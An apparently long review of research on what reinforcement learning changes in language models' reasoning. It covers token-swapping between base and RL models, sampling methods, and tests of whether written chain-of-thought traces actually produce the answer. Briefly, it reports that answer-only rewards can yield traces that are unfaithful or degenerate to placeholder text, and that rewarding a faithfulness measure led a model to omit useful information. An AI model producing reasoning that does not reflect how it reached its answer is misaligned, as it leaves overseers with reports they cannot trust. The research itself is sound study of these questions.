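Gemma is the exception. It had failed 9,600 times in a row on the test problems, yet reinforcement learning alone taught it to solve about half of them. Qu went back to the 2,000 training problems and found that Gemma had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes probably gave the training something to reinforce. A score of zero on a test set is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will produce correct answers to reinforce during training.

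On this account, Yuan and colleagues succeeded because their starting model could already solve two-function problems given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning made those successes common, and what the model learned also worked on more deeply nested problems. When the starting model almost never succeeds, training stalls. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning on combined examples brought the model to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 50.

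A model also seems limited in what it can build from its existing skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model's success rate on certain unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 percent, but it stayed near zero when the motion was of a qualitatively different kind.

### Chess puzzles with every move visible

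With models like Llama, nobody can rule out that pre-training included something close to the "new" skill. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by pre-training models from scratch on known data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on human chess games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward only if every move was correct.

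Chess lets researchers compare probabilities for every legal move, not just final scores. For each position, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 traces and averaged the probability that the model gave each move after them. They then compared the fine-tuned model with the same model during reinforcement learning, and sorted most of the changes into three kinds:

- In amplification, the correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
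- In tail discovery, the correct move had a probability below 5 percent and rose from outside the top three into it.
- In wrong-mode amplification, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely.

Amplification dominated on the easiest of five difficulty levels. On harder puzzles, tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification became more common, and sometimes they happened together. In one of the hardest puzzles, the correct move rose from a low probability to first place, while a competing wrong move kept a large share of the probability.

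In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning. Training made some previously unlikely moves more likely, but on other puzzles it strengthened a mistake that extra attempts would then repeat. This mixture helps explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@k doesn't.

After 750 steps, reinforcement learning had reordered a 50-million-weight model's moves as well as sharpened its preferences. Sharpening alone would resemble lowering the sampling temperature, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales. The best-fitting power was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17 percent of the change. Fitting a separate power for each position explained about half the change in the typical case.

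Tail discovery isn't necessarily evidence of a new ability. A move with a probability of 4 percent counts as in the tail, but it has a 48 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Shen and colleagues describe such moves as nearly absent before training, but Yue and colleagues could fairly describe many of them as existing solutions that training made more likely.

### New steps in an artificial grammar

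Abdulsalam and colleagues looked for steps that the training data never contained. They used a grammar with 20 symbols, each of which can expand into certain strings. If *b* can expand into *dff*, for example, a model can contract *dff* back to *b*. They pre-trained a small model on long chains of single expansions and contractions. For reinforcement learning, they gave it an expanded string and rewarded it for reaching the original symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the final symbol and the format, not on whether each step followed the rules.

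At the lowest difficulty, the model can work through one contraction at a time within the token limit, but harder problems need shortcuts. A macro contraction combines successive contractions into one step. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* to *a*, the model can go straight from *bae* to *a*. A parallel contraction makes independent changes in one step, such as turning *dffae* into *bc*. Since the rules are known, a program can tell both kinds of valid shortcut from an invalid one that happens to lead to the right symbol.

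Reinforcement learning first made the model better at single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 steps and outnumbered single contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions came later still. By the end, the model was mostly reusing macros from earlier in training instead of finding new shortcuts.

At the two highest difficulty levels, the pre-trained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the RL model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. This is strong evidence that the model could not practically produce complete solutions before RL. But the problems were hard only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the pre-trained model might have solved some of them one contraction at a time, so the new ability may have been solving them briefly.

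Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but far more of them were invalid. It trains the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that didn't prevent success. GRPO's negative advantages filter out many of those steps because those steps also appear in failed attempts.

The result also depended on how the contractions were arranged in pre-training. Macros emerged early in reinforcement learning when several contractions often came in a row, but hardly appeared when the researchers broke up these sequences and kept the total number of contractions about the same. Evidently, the model had to be pre-trained on consecutive reductions before reinforcement learning could compress them.

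Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at four difficulty levels that required shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

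The model succeeded with two shortcuts that the training problems required on all 42 test circuits where they applied, even though the variable names were new. It succeeded with a closely related shortcut, which training had never required, on seven out of nine circuits. It failed on all eleven circuits that tested a structurally different shortcut, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to "X". The model had learned more than particular strings, but what it learned was much narrower than a general ability to find shortcuts.

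### "Elicited" and "new"

Researchers who say that training elicited an ability mean that the base model already had it. That claim and the claim that the ability is new often describe the same change. If training raises the rate of a correct solution from one attempt in 10,000 to one in two, it has made a solution the base model could already produce 5,000 times more likely. It has also given the model an ability that nobody could have relied on the base model to show. The choice of description then depends on whether "ability" means competence (what the model can do at all) or performance (what it does reliably), and further measurement won't settle that.

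If training only elicited an ability the base model already had, we should be able to bring it out in other ways, such as changing the prompt, showing the model a few examples or sampling a few hundred attempts. If the base model still fails after all of these, while the RL model succeeds on problems unlike those in its training, the ability is better described as new, though only relative to the prompts and number of attempts tried.

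Whether an ability counts as new can also depend on how broadly it is defined. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' model could already apply each function and occasionally combine two. After training, it solved five-function problems in one attempt in 25, which was new for practical purposes. It is reasonable to say either that reinforcement learning elicited the model's skill at combining functions or that it enabled the model to solve deeper problems.

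A researcher could test whether an ability to check is new by stopping traces just after an error and letting the base model continue each one many times. Qu proposes a similar test for whole solutions, where the base model tries to finish a correct solution from its first few steps. If the base model catches the error in one continuation out of 50 and the RL model in one out of two, training has made an existing check more reliable. If the base model never catches it in thousands of continuations, the check is new, at least for that number of samples. The result may well depend on the kind of error. In the problem about the 900 residents, Qwen2.5-7B rejected a negative number of people but missed two errors of 100 each.

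## Finding which written choices carry the gain

A base model that fails a problem on its own may solve it when its RL version writes some of the words. Researchers can have the two models write a trace together to test which of the RL model's choices make it more accurate.

### Swapping tokens

The base model and the RL model each compute probabilities for the next token of the same unfinished trace. If both give the same most likely token, the base model samples the next token as usual. If not, the RL model's most likely token is added to the trace. This repeats until the trace ends. The base model generates most of the tokens in the finished trace.

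In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it they had trained with GRPO, with no fine-tuning beforehand. They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. Out of 1,920 attempts each, the base model got 192 right (10.00 percent), the RL model 371 (19.32 percent) and the hybrid 354 (18.44 percent).

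The recovery rate is the share of the RL model's gain that an intervention on the base model reproduces. For the hybrid, in correct attempts, it is

$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{RL} - \text{base}} = \frac{354 - 192}{371 - 192} \approx 90.5\%$$

With only 120 problems, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 77 to 109 percent. A rate above 100 percent means the intervention beat the RL model, as the hybrid did on MATH-500, scoring 85.25 percent to the RL model's 84.37.

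About 4 percent of the hybrid's tokens came from the RL model, which is still around 250 tokens per trace. The hybrid's traces averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 6,504 for the RL model and only 3,248 for the base model. An early swap can change everything the base model writes after it and the length of the trace.

### What the method guarantees

Some of this recovery is built into the method. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) made the same swaps with greedy decoding and matched the RL model's score exactly for all four pairs of models they tested. The scores had to match, because using the RL model's token wherever the two models disagree reproduces the RL model's own trace token for token.

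Zhang and colleagues' hybrid can differ from the RL model because the base model samples wherever the two agree. But any hybrid gets closer to the RL model as the swapping rule becomes more sensitive. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a rule that swaps wherever the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The divergence between the hybrid's traces and the RL model's is then at most $\varepsilon$ times the average number of positions not swapped. We therefore learn little from a high recovery rate alone, and more from how few swaps are enough and whether other swaps would work as well.

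Other swaps work much worse. When Akgül and colleagues inserted random alternatives from the base model's twenty most likely tokens, accuracy was no better than the base model's and often lower. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that targeted swaps at about 4 percent of positions did better than swaps at random positions or only at the start of the response, even when those two methods replaced 25 percent of the tokens.

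The share of tokens needed varies with the models and with the rule for choosing which positions to swap. In the same paper, a Llama base model needed about 20 percent of its tokens from a stronger model to close 91 percent of the pass@8 gap between them. The stronger model had learned to reason by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning does. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several rules for choosing positions. All of them could reach the RL model's accuracy, but with different numbers of swaps, so there is no unique set of decisive tokens.

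Most of the borrowed tokens were already likely under the base model. In Akgül and colleagues' four model pairs, the RL model's choice was among the base model's top five at 97 to 99 percent of the positions where the two models' choices differed, and on average it ranked about second.

### Swaps in both directions

Meng and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, with the RL model writing the trace and the base model supplying the swaps. They used Qwen2.5-32B and two RL versions of it. SimpleRL was trained with ordinary GRPO. DAPO was trained with a variant that drops the KL penalty and lets probabilities rise further before clipping. Instead of comparing only the top tokens, the researchers swapped wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. They also limited the number of swaps and let the main model finish alone once it reached the limit. These are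 the results on AIME 2024:

| RL version | Tokens swapped in | Swaps per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into the base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into the RL model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into the base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into the RL model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

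Accuracy changed gradually in both directions as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the gain accumulates over many choices rather than depending on one.

The forward swaps show that the borrowed tokens are enough to produce the gain. The reverse swaps suggest that the RL model's gain also depends on them, but another explanation is that any interruption might derail a long trace. The base model's tokens mostly made sense in context, which makes that explanation less likely. A better control would insert the RL model's own second-choice tokens at the same positions.

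### The opening word

All 1,920 of Zhang and colleagues' hybrid traces began with "Alright", because the RL model preferred it and the base model did not. To see how much this word contributed, they made the base model begin with it and write the rest alone. In another test, they kept the opening and used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed.

| Condition | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
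|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

Starting with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. This figure is rough because the base model's accuracy varied between 8.2 and 10.26 percent across runs, and starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61 percent.

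Part of the benefit may come from fixing a formatting problem. In 43 percent of the hybrid traces, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", a chat-template label. The base model would apparently have continued the template instead of answering. If so, some of this gain resembles the template adaptation that Wu and colleagues found in another Qwen model.

The later swaps raised accuracy 5.2 points above the level reached with "Alright" alone (95 percent interval 3.1 to 7.6). Using the base model's top token at the disagreements added only 1.5 points. Most of the later gain therefore came from the RL model's particular choices, and less from avoiding unlucky samples at uncertain points.

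The 5.2 points from the later swaps are 56 percent of the RL gain. This and the 35 percent from "Alright" add up to the hybrid's 90.5 percent only because the researchers measured the later swaps on traces that already had the new opening. The later swaps might add more or less to a trace that starts differently, so the two percentages are not separate shares of what RL taught the model.

In other experiments, the opening alone was enough to raise accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made OLMo-3-7B begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, while its RL version scored 75 percent. Qwen3-14B went from 72 to 87 percent when it began with "Alright,". Reinforcement learning also made these openings much more common, raising the probability of OLMo-3's opening from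 14 to 65 percent. The two studies used different models, prompts, training and token limits, so it isn't clear why the opening mattered less in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

An opening word can have an effect because of the text it appears with in the training data. "Okay" begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of OLMo-3's pre-training. Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated a short version of this stage. When responses began with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500, up from 2.4 percent with the unedited data. This was close to the same model's score of 38.3 percent with "Okay". For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no opening that helped.

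OLMo-3 wrote phrases such as "let me double-check" in 97 percent of the responses that began with "Okay" but only 5 percent of those that began with "To". Reinforcement learning could therefore make checks far more common just by making the model open with "Okay" more often, without changing how it decides to check later in the response.

### Inserting "Wait" by rule

Zhang and colleagues' RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. That is a nineteenfold increase per response but about ninefold per token, because the RL model's responses were twice as long. The hybrid also wrote it 5.7 times per response.

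If the word itself helped, inserting it into the base model's text should raise accuracy. The researchers tested this with fixed rules that didn't use the RL model. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model was about to write a section header straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.00 to 4.48 percent. A similar rule forced "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining", and lowered accuracy to 4.32 percent. Using both rules lowered it to 2.29 percent. Raising the score of "Re" without forcing it gave an accuracy of about 8.5 percent, a drop within the variation between runs.

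Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.25 percent. When the rule applied, it often did so four to ten times in the same response, and all 282 responses with at least six insertions were wrong.

The totals make it unlikely that those responses were failing anyway. The rule never applied in 1,472 responses, and 117 of those were right. It applied in the other 448, and only 3 of those were right. The rule can't affect a response before it first applies, so the base model should get about 117 right among responses like the first group with or without it. The base model normally gets 192 right in total, so without the insertions it should have got about 75 of the other 448 right. Even its worst run would imply about 40.

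In one of the hybrid's traces, the only "Wait" comes just after a mistake, which shows what the rules lack. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The hybrid finds 51 pairs in one family of solutions and 67 in another, and adds them to get 118. At this point, the base model's most likely next token is a section header, and the RL model's is "Wait". The hybrid then checks whether the two families overlap, finds that both contain (0, 0), and gives the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of that check, although it never reached 117 in its own 16 attempts.

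A rule that applies after every formula would often interrupt sound working. Even a well-timed "Wait" doesn't always correct a mistake. In a problem about a rhombus, the hybrid's trace places the diagonals along the coordinate axes without justification. After a borrowed "Wait", the trace rightly questions this assumption, but then keeps it and reaches a wrong answer.

In these tests, adding more "Wait"s by crude rules was not enough to reproduce the gain. The tests don't show whether the RL model's advantage comes from when it pauses or from how it guides the text afterwards. The hybrid also takes other tokens from the RL model, including some that may help the check succeed. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the RL model's reflective words, in the places where it puts them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

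Such words were also a small part of what the hybrid borrowed. In 38 correct hybrid traces for problems that the base model had failed 16 times, openings, pauses and "Re" together made up 2.6 percent of the changes. Three quarters of the changes were to ordinary wording.

### Sharpening the base model instead

If reinforcement learning works by sharpening the base model's existing preferences, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce the same gain without any borrowed tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes such a method, called power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete trace to a power $\alpha$, usually 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

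Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with "Factor" 40 percent of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60 percent of the time, it begins with "Try" and chooses evenly among three continuations, so each of those traces has a probability of 20 percent. With $\alpha = 2$, power sampling squares the probability of each whole trace. "Factor" gets a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and "Try" gets $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the model chooses "Factor" 57 percent of the time. At the equivalent temperature, 0.5, the first-token probabilities are squared instead, which gives weights of $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$, and the model chooses "Factor" only 31 percent of the time.

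Nobody can list every possible trace, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program repeatedly rewrites a trace from a random point onwards and decides whether to keep the new version, mainly according to how probable it is under the base model. On MATH-500, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
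|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, but lowering the base model's temperature alone recovered 67 percent. Much of the apparent gain in this comparison came from sampling the base model at a high temperature.

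Zhang and colleagues sampled their base model at temperature 0.6, which left less room for improvement. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain in three pairs of models, while the hybrid recovered at least 86 percent.

On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.58 percent on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.00 for ordinary sampling and 16.67 for greedy decoding. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.75 percent, about the same as greedy decoding. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12 to 22 percent, and the share that ended in repetition from 7 to 13 percent. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so power sampling, which favours probable text, may favour loops. This is less of a problem for short answers, and the answers in Karan and Du's experiments averaged only 679 tokens.

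The failure on AIME may reflect the sampling program more than sharpening itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) report in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such programs don't reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computing. A simpler method, which periodically keeps the most probable partial traces and discards the rest, reproduced most of the programs' gains. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the intended distribution more closely. This helped only some models on some tasks, so poor approximation doesn't seem to have been the problem.

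### Many attempts at each problem

Borrowing single tokens from the RL model preserves more of the base model's variety than using the RL model for every token. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, defined as the first 300 characters. The RL model produced 3.2, and the hybrid that borrows tokens produced 9.7.

The hybrid also did better with many attempts, reaching a pass@256 of 67.5 percent, compared with 61.4 for the RL model and 61.6 for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Using the RL model for 92 percent of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave 61.5 percent, so the benefit came from combining the models within a trace.

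This comparison is by number of attempts, but each hybrid attempt takes roughly twice as much compute as one by the RL model, because the hybrid runs both models at every token and its traces are about as long. The hybrid's advantage disappears when compute is roughly equal. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0 percent of the problems, slightly fewer than the RL model solved with 256.

The RL model's choices helped solve more problems in the hybrid, where it didn't write the whole trace. The RL model's lower pass@256 had looked like evidence that its training only narrows what the base model can do. The hybrid's result complicates that reading, though it doesn't show that the solutions were new.

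### What the RL model still does

Swapping tokens is a causal test because researchers change the text and measure the effect on the answer. This is stronger evidence than finding that correct traces contain more of some word. But the swaps show only the effect of the text, and the number of swapped tokens is a poor measure of how much help the base model gets.

A single token can carry the result of a calculation. In one geometry problem, the base model was about to write that a length was 0, but the RL model's token changed it to 6. About 2 percent of the changes in the 38 traces replaced one number with another. In an extreme case, a base model could write thousands of tokens of useless reasoning and then borrow the three digits of the answer. The recovery rate would be high and the share of borrowed tokens tiny, even though the RL model had solved the problem.

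The RL model also processes the entire trace and computes token probabilities at every position, including the 96 percent where the base model writes the token. Finding the important positions is easier than choosing the tokens to put there. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty alone was a good guide to where the RL model's probabilities differed most from its own. Given one such position and one other, the base model was more uncertain at the first about 95 percent of the time. But using the base model's top token where the two models disagreed helped only a little, and using fixed words there did harm. The RL model mainly contributes the choice of token, which depends on everything written so far.

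*Sparse but Critical* (2026), Qwen Pilot's summary of work by Meng and colleagues, concludes that reinforcement learning is less like rewriting the model than making sparse, high-impact modifications. This fairly describes the next-token probabilities, but the changes inside the model may not be equally sparse. The RL model might prefer "Wait" after the faulty total because training altered one attention head, or because it made small changes in every layer. The hybrid would write the same trace in both cases.

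## Checking whether the written steps produce the answer

Using the RL model's words makes the base model more accurate, but this doesn't show whether a given step in the RL model's trace helps produce its answer. A step that doesn't help can become common in training just because it follows choices that do. To test a step, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Ways of changing a trace

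Suppose a model has to find the cost of three tickets at 14 dollars each plus a 5 dollar booking fee. It writes "3 × 14 = 42", then "42 + 5 = 47", then "Let me check: 14 + 14 + 14 + 5 = 47", and answers 47.

A researcher could cut the trace after the first line and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is still 47, the model didn't need the other two lines. The researcher could also delete only the check, to test whether the model needed that line. Another test is to change 42 to 43 and let the model continue. An answer of 48 would show that the model used the altered line.

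Replacing the whole trace with filler, such as a row of dots of the same length, tests whether the trace's content matters or only its extra tokens. A model does some computation at every token, so even dots could help. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) recounts that an early test of commercial models found no benefit from filler. Later, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18 to 34 percent. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports gains from filler in many leading models. Because filler can itself raise accuracy, researchers also need a comparison with no trace at all.

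These tests check whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer, which is separate from whether a reader could reach the answer from the trace alone. A model might depend heavily on a trace too vague for anyone else to follow, or it might write out a perfect solution after settling on its answer.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed measures for both questions and tracked them during reinforcement learning.

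Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, comes from cutting the trace at every token. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to its own final answer after the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from the midpoint between them. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or any other. The divergence is zero when $p_k$ equals $p_T$ and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

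If the answer's probability is 95 percent from the first token onwards, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 10 percent for the first 80 percent of the trace and then jumps to 95, each cut before the jump contributes 0.43, and CIR is $0.8 \times 0.43 \approx 0.34$. If the jump comes after only a tenth of the trace, CIR is about 0.04, even though the model needed that tenth. A low CIR can therefore mean either that the trace was unnecessary or that most of it came after the jump.

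To measure Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), a program first deletes every occurrence of the answer from the trace. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the trace to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because a trace can score 1 with steps missing.

### What rewarding the answer did

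The researchers used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix or decoding a cipher. The reward depended on the final answer, and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Tasks that scored higher before training tended to score higher afterwards. Two other sizes of Qwen and a Llama model also ended with low scores on many tasks, although SR generally rose in the largest of these, which has 7 billion weights. At the end of training, the Llama model's entire trace on a number puzzle called futoshiki was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

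Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer directly, without writing a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this beat training with a trace by about 5 percentage points on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, training with a trace was better by 18 points. This comparison is the study's most convincing evidence, because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to a damaged trace. The low CIR and SR scores mostly came from puzzles that the model could learn to solve without writing out any steps.

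Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also rose when the researchers used the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy went from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding answers alone can therefore produce traces that the answers depend on, probably when the model has no easier way to answer correctly.

### Training for traces that matter

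For eight of the tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. These are the approximate scores after the reinforcement learning that followed:

| Traces used in fine-tuning | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30 percent without fine-tuning and at 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of traces. Two or eight examples can't teach a model much about a puzzle, so they probably showed it how to lay out its work.

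Adding CIR or SR to the reward generally raised both measures without using outside traces, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could easily raise SR by restating the question in its trace, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and scored the traces again. They still found an improvement.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a drawback to rewarding CIR. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle. Adding CIR to the reward made little difference to accuracy on those puzzles (32.5 percent, compared with 34.5 without it), but accuracy on five unfamiliar kinds was lower (34.2 percent, compared with 41.8). Traces averaged 316 tokens, down from 1,890 with the ordinary reward, and only 30 percent of them explicitly derived the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to leave out useful information, so its answers depended more on guesswork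 and were easier to change by cutting the trace.

Their alternative is to shuffle the lines of a trace and reward the model when shuffling makes its answer less likely. Accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8 percent. Shuffling keeps every line but can change what a line means, since "add this to the previous total" refers to something else once the line has moved.

### Traces from the wrong problem

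A trace can also help without being correct. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* explored it, and a correct path. A* follows strict rules, so a program could check every step in the trained models' traces. For a second training set, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with another maze's record.

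On mazes without loops, a model trained only on paths solved 10.0 percent, a model trained with the right records solved 79.9 percent, and one trained with the wrong records solved 83.3 percent. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained with the wrong records solved 89.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained with the right ones.

The researchers then applied GRPO. On the mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model trained with the right records rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. On the mazes without loops, accuracy also rose, but nearly all the correct solutions still had valid traces. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning has improved.

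It is unclear how the wrong records helped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because replacing only a small share of the right records with wrong ones lowered accuracy. The extra tokens may also have let the models do more computation, as filler tokens can.

The wrong solutions that helped Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments still contained useful behaviours such as checking, but the shuffled records were unrelated to the maze in question. The maze models were small and trained only on mazes. However, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar result in question answering, where fine-tuning on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed fine-tuning on correct traces.

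### Banning "Wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) lowered the scores of words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check" so far that a model would almost never sample them. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's traces became 31 percent shorter, and its accuracy went from 66.7 to 68.0 percent. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalising such words barely changed accuracy on either easy or hard MATH-500 problems.

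With 30 problems and five runs, QwQ's gain is two more correct attempts out of 150. The experiment couldn't have detected a small loss either. Reaching the token limit counted as a failure, and shorter traces are less likely to reach it, so this benefit could hide some harm from losing useful checks. A different model's accuracy on one set of questions about images fell from 34.8 to 27.5 percent.

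Models can also check their work using different words. Under the ban, Qwen3-32B still noticed a false solution to an equation and discarded it. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that when a model was prevented from writing "Wait" where it gave the word a low probability, it could still introduce the reflections it needed with other words. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) selected the words at which the model's internal activity carried the most information about the correct answer, and found that banning them clearly lowered accuracy. The bans show that models can often do without particular words, but they don't establish whether models can do without checking.

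*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that more than 90 percent of the reflections after a first candidate answer left it unchanged. Confirming a correct answer doesn't change the outcome of that attempt, but checking may catch a mistake in another.

### Problems too hard to answer directly

Traces matter most on problems that the model can't solve without them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 at many points in its traces and made it choose an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, these forced answers often matched its final answer from the start, well before another language model could tell from the trace what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers began near chance and improved at about the same rate as the other model's guesses.

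Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in traces that had led to correct answers and let the model continue. When they changed a number or an operation, Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5 percent on harder arithmetic with several steps. On multiple-choice questions, which shared the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts. The model apparently works out easy results itself but relies on the written ones when it can't easily redo the work.

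Even when a model needs its trace to answer, a long stretch of that trace can be unnecessary. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only traces that the model needed. In each one, they located the sentence that most increased the model's confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, that sentence typically came 43 to 68 percent of the way through.

They then changed some of the numbers in its AIME traces by up to 5. When they cut off everything after that sentence and changed 20 percent of the numbers before the cut, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of traces. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20 percent of the numbers after the sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also reports that removing the last 67.4 percent of reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by only 8.6 percent.

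Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. But when they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28 percent of traces. Those steps evidently still affect the answer in some traces, even if the model can reach it without them.

### Steps that do the same work

Damaging the later steps also leaves the original working in place. In the ticket example, the check and the line before it both give 47, so changing the number in only one of them might not affect the answer. Each would seem unnecessary when tested alone, though the model may need one of them.

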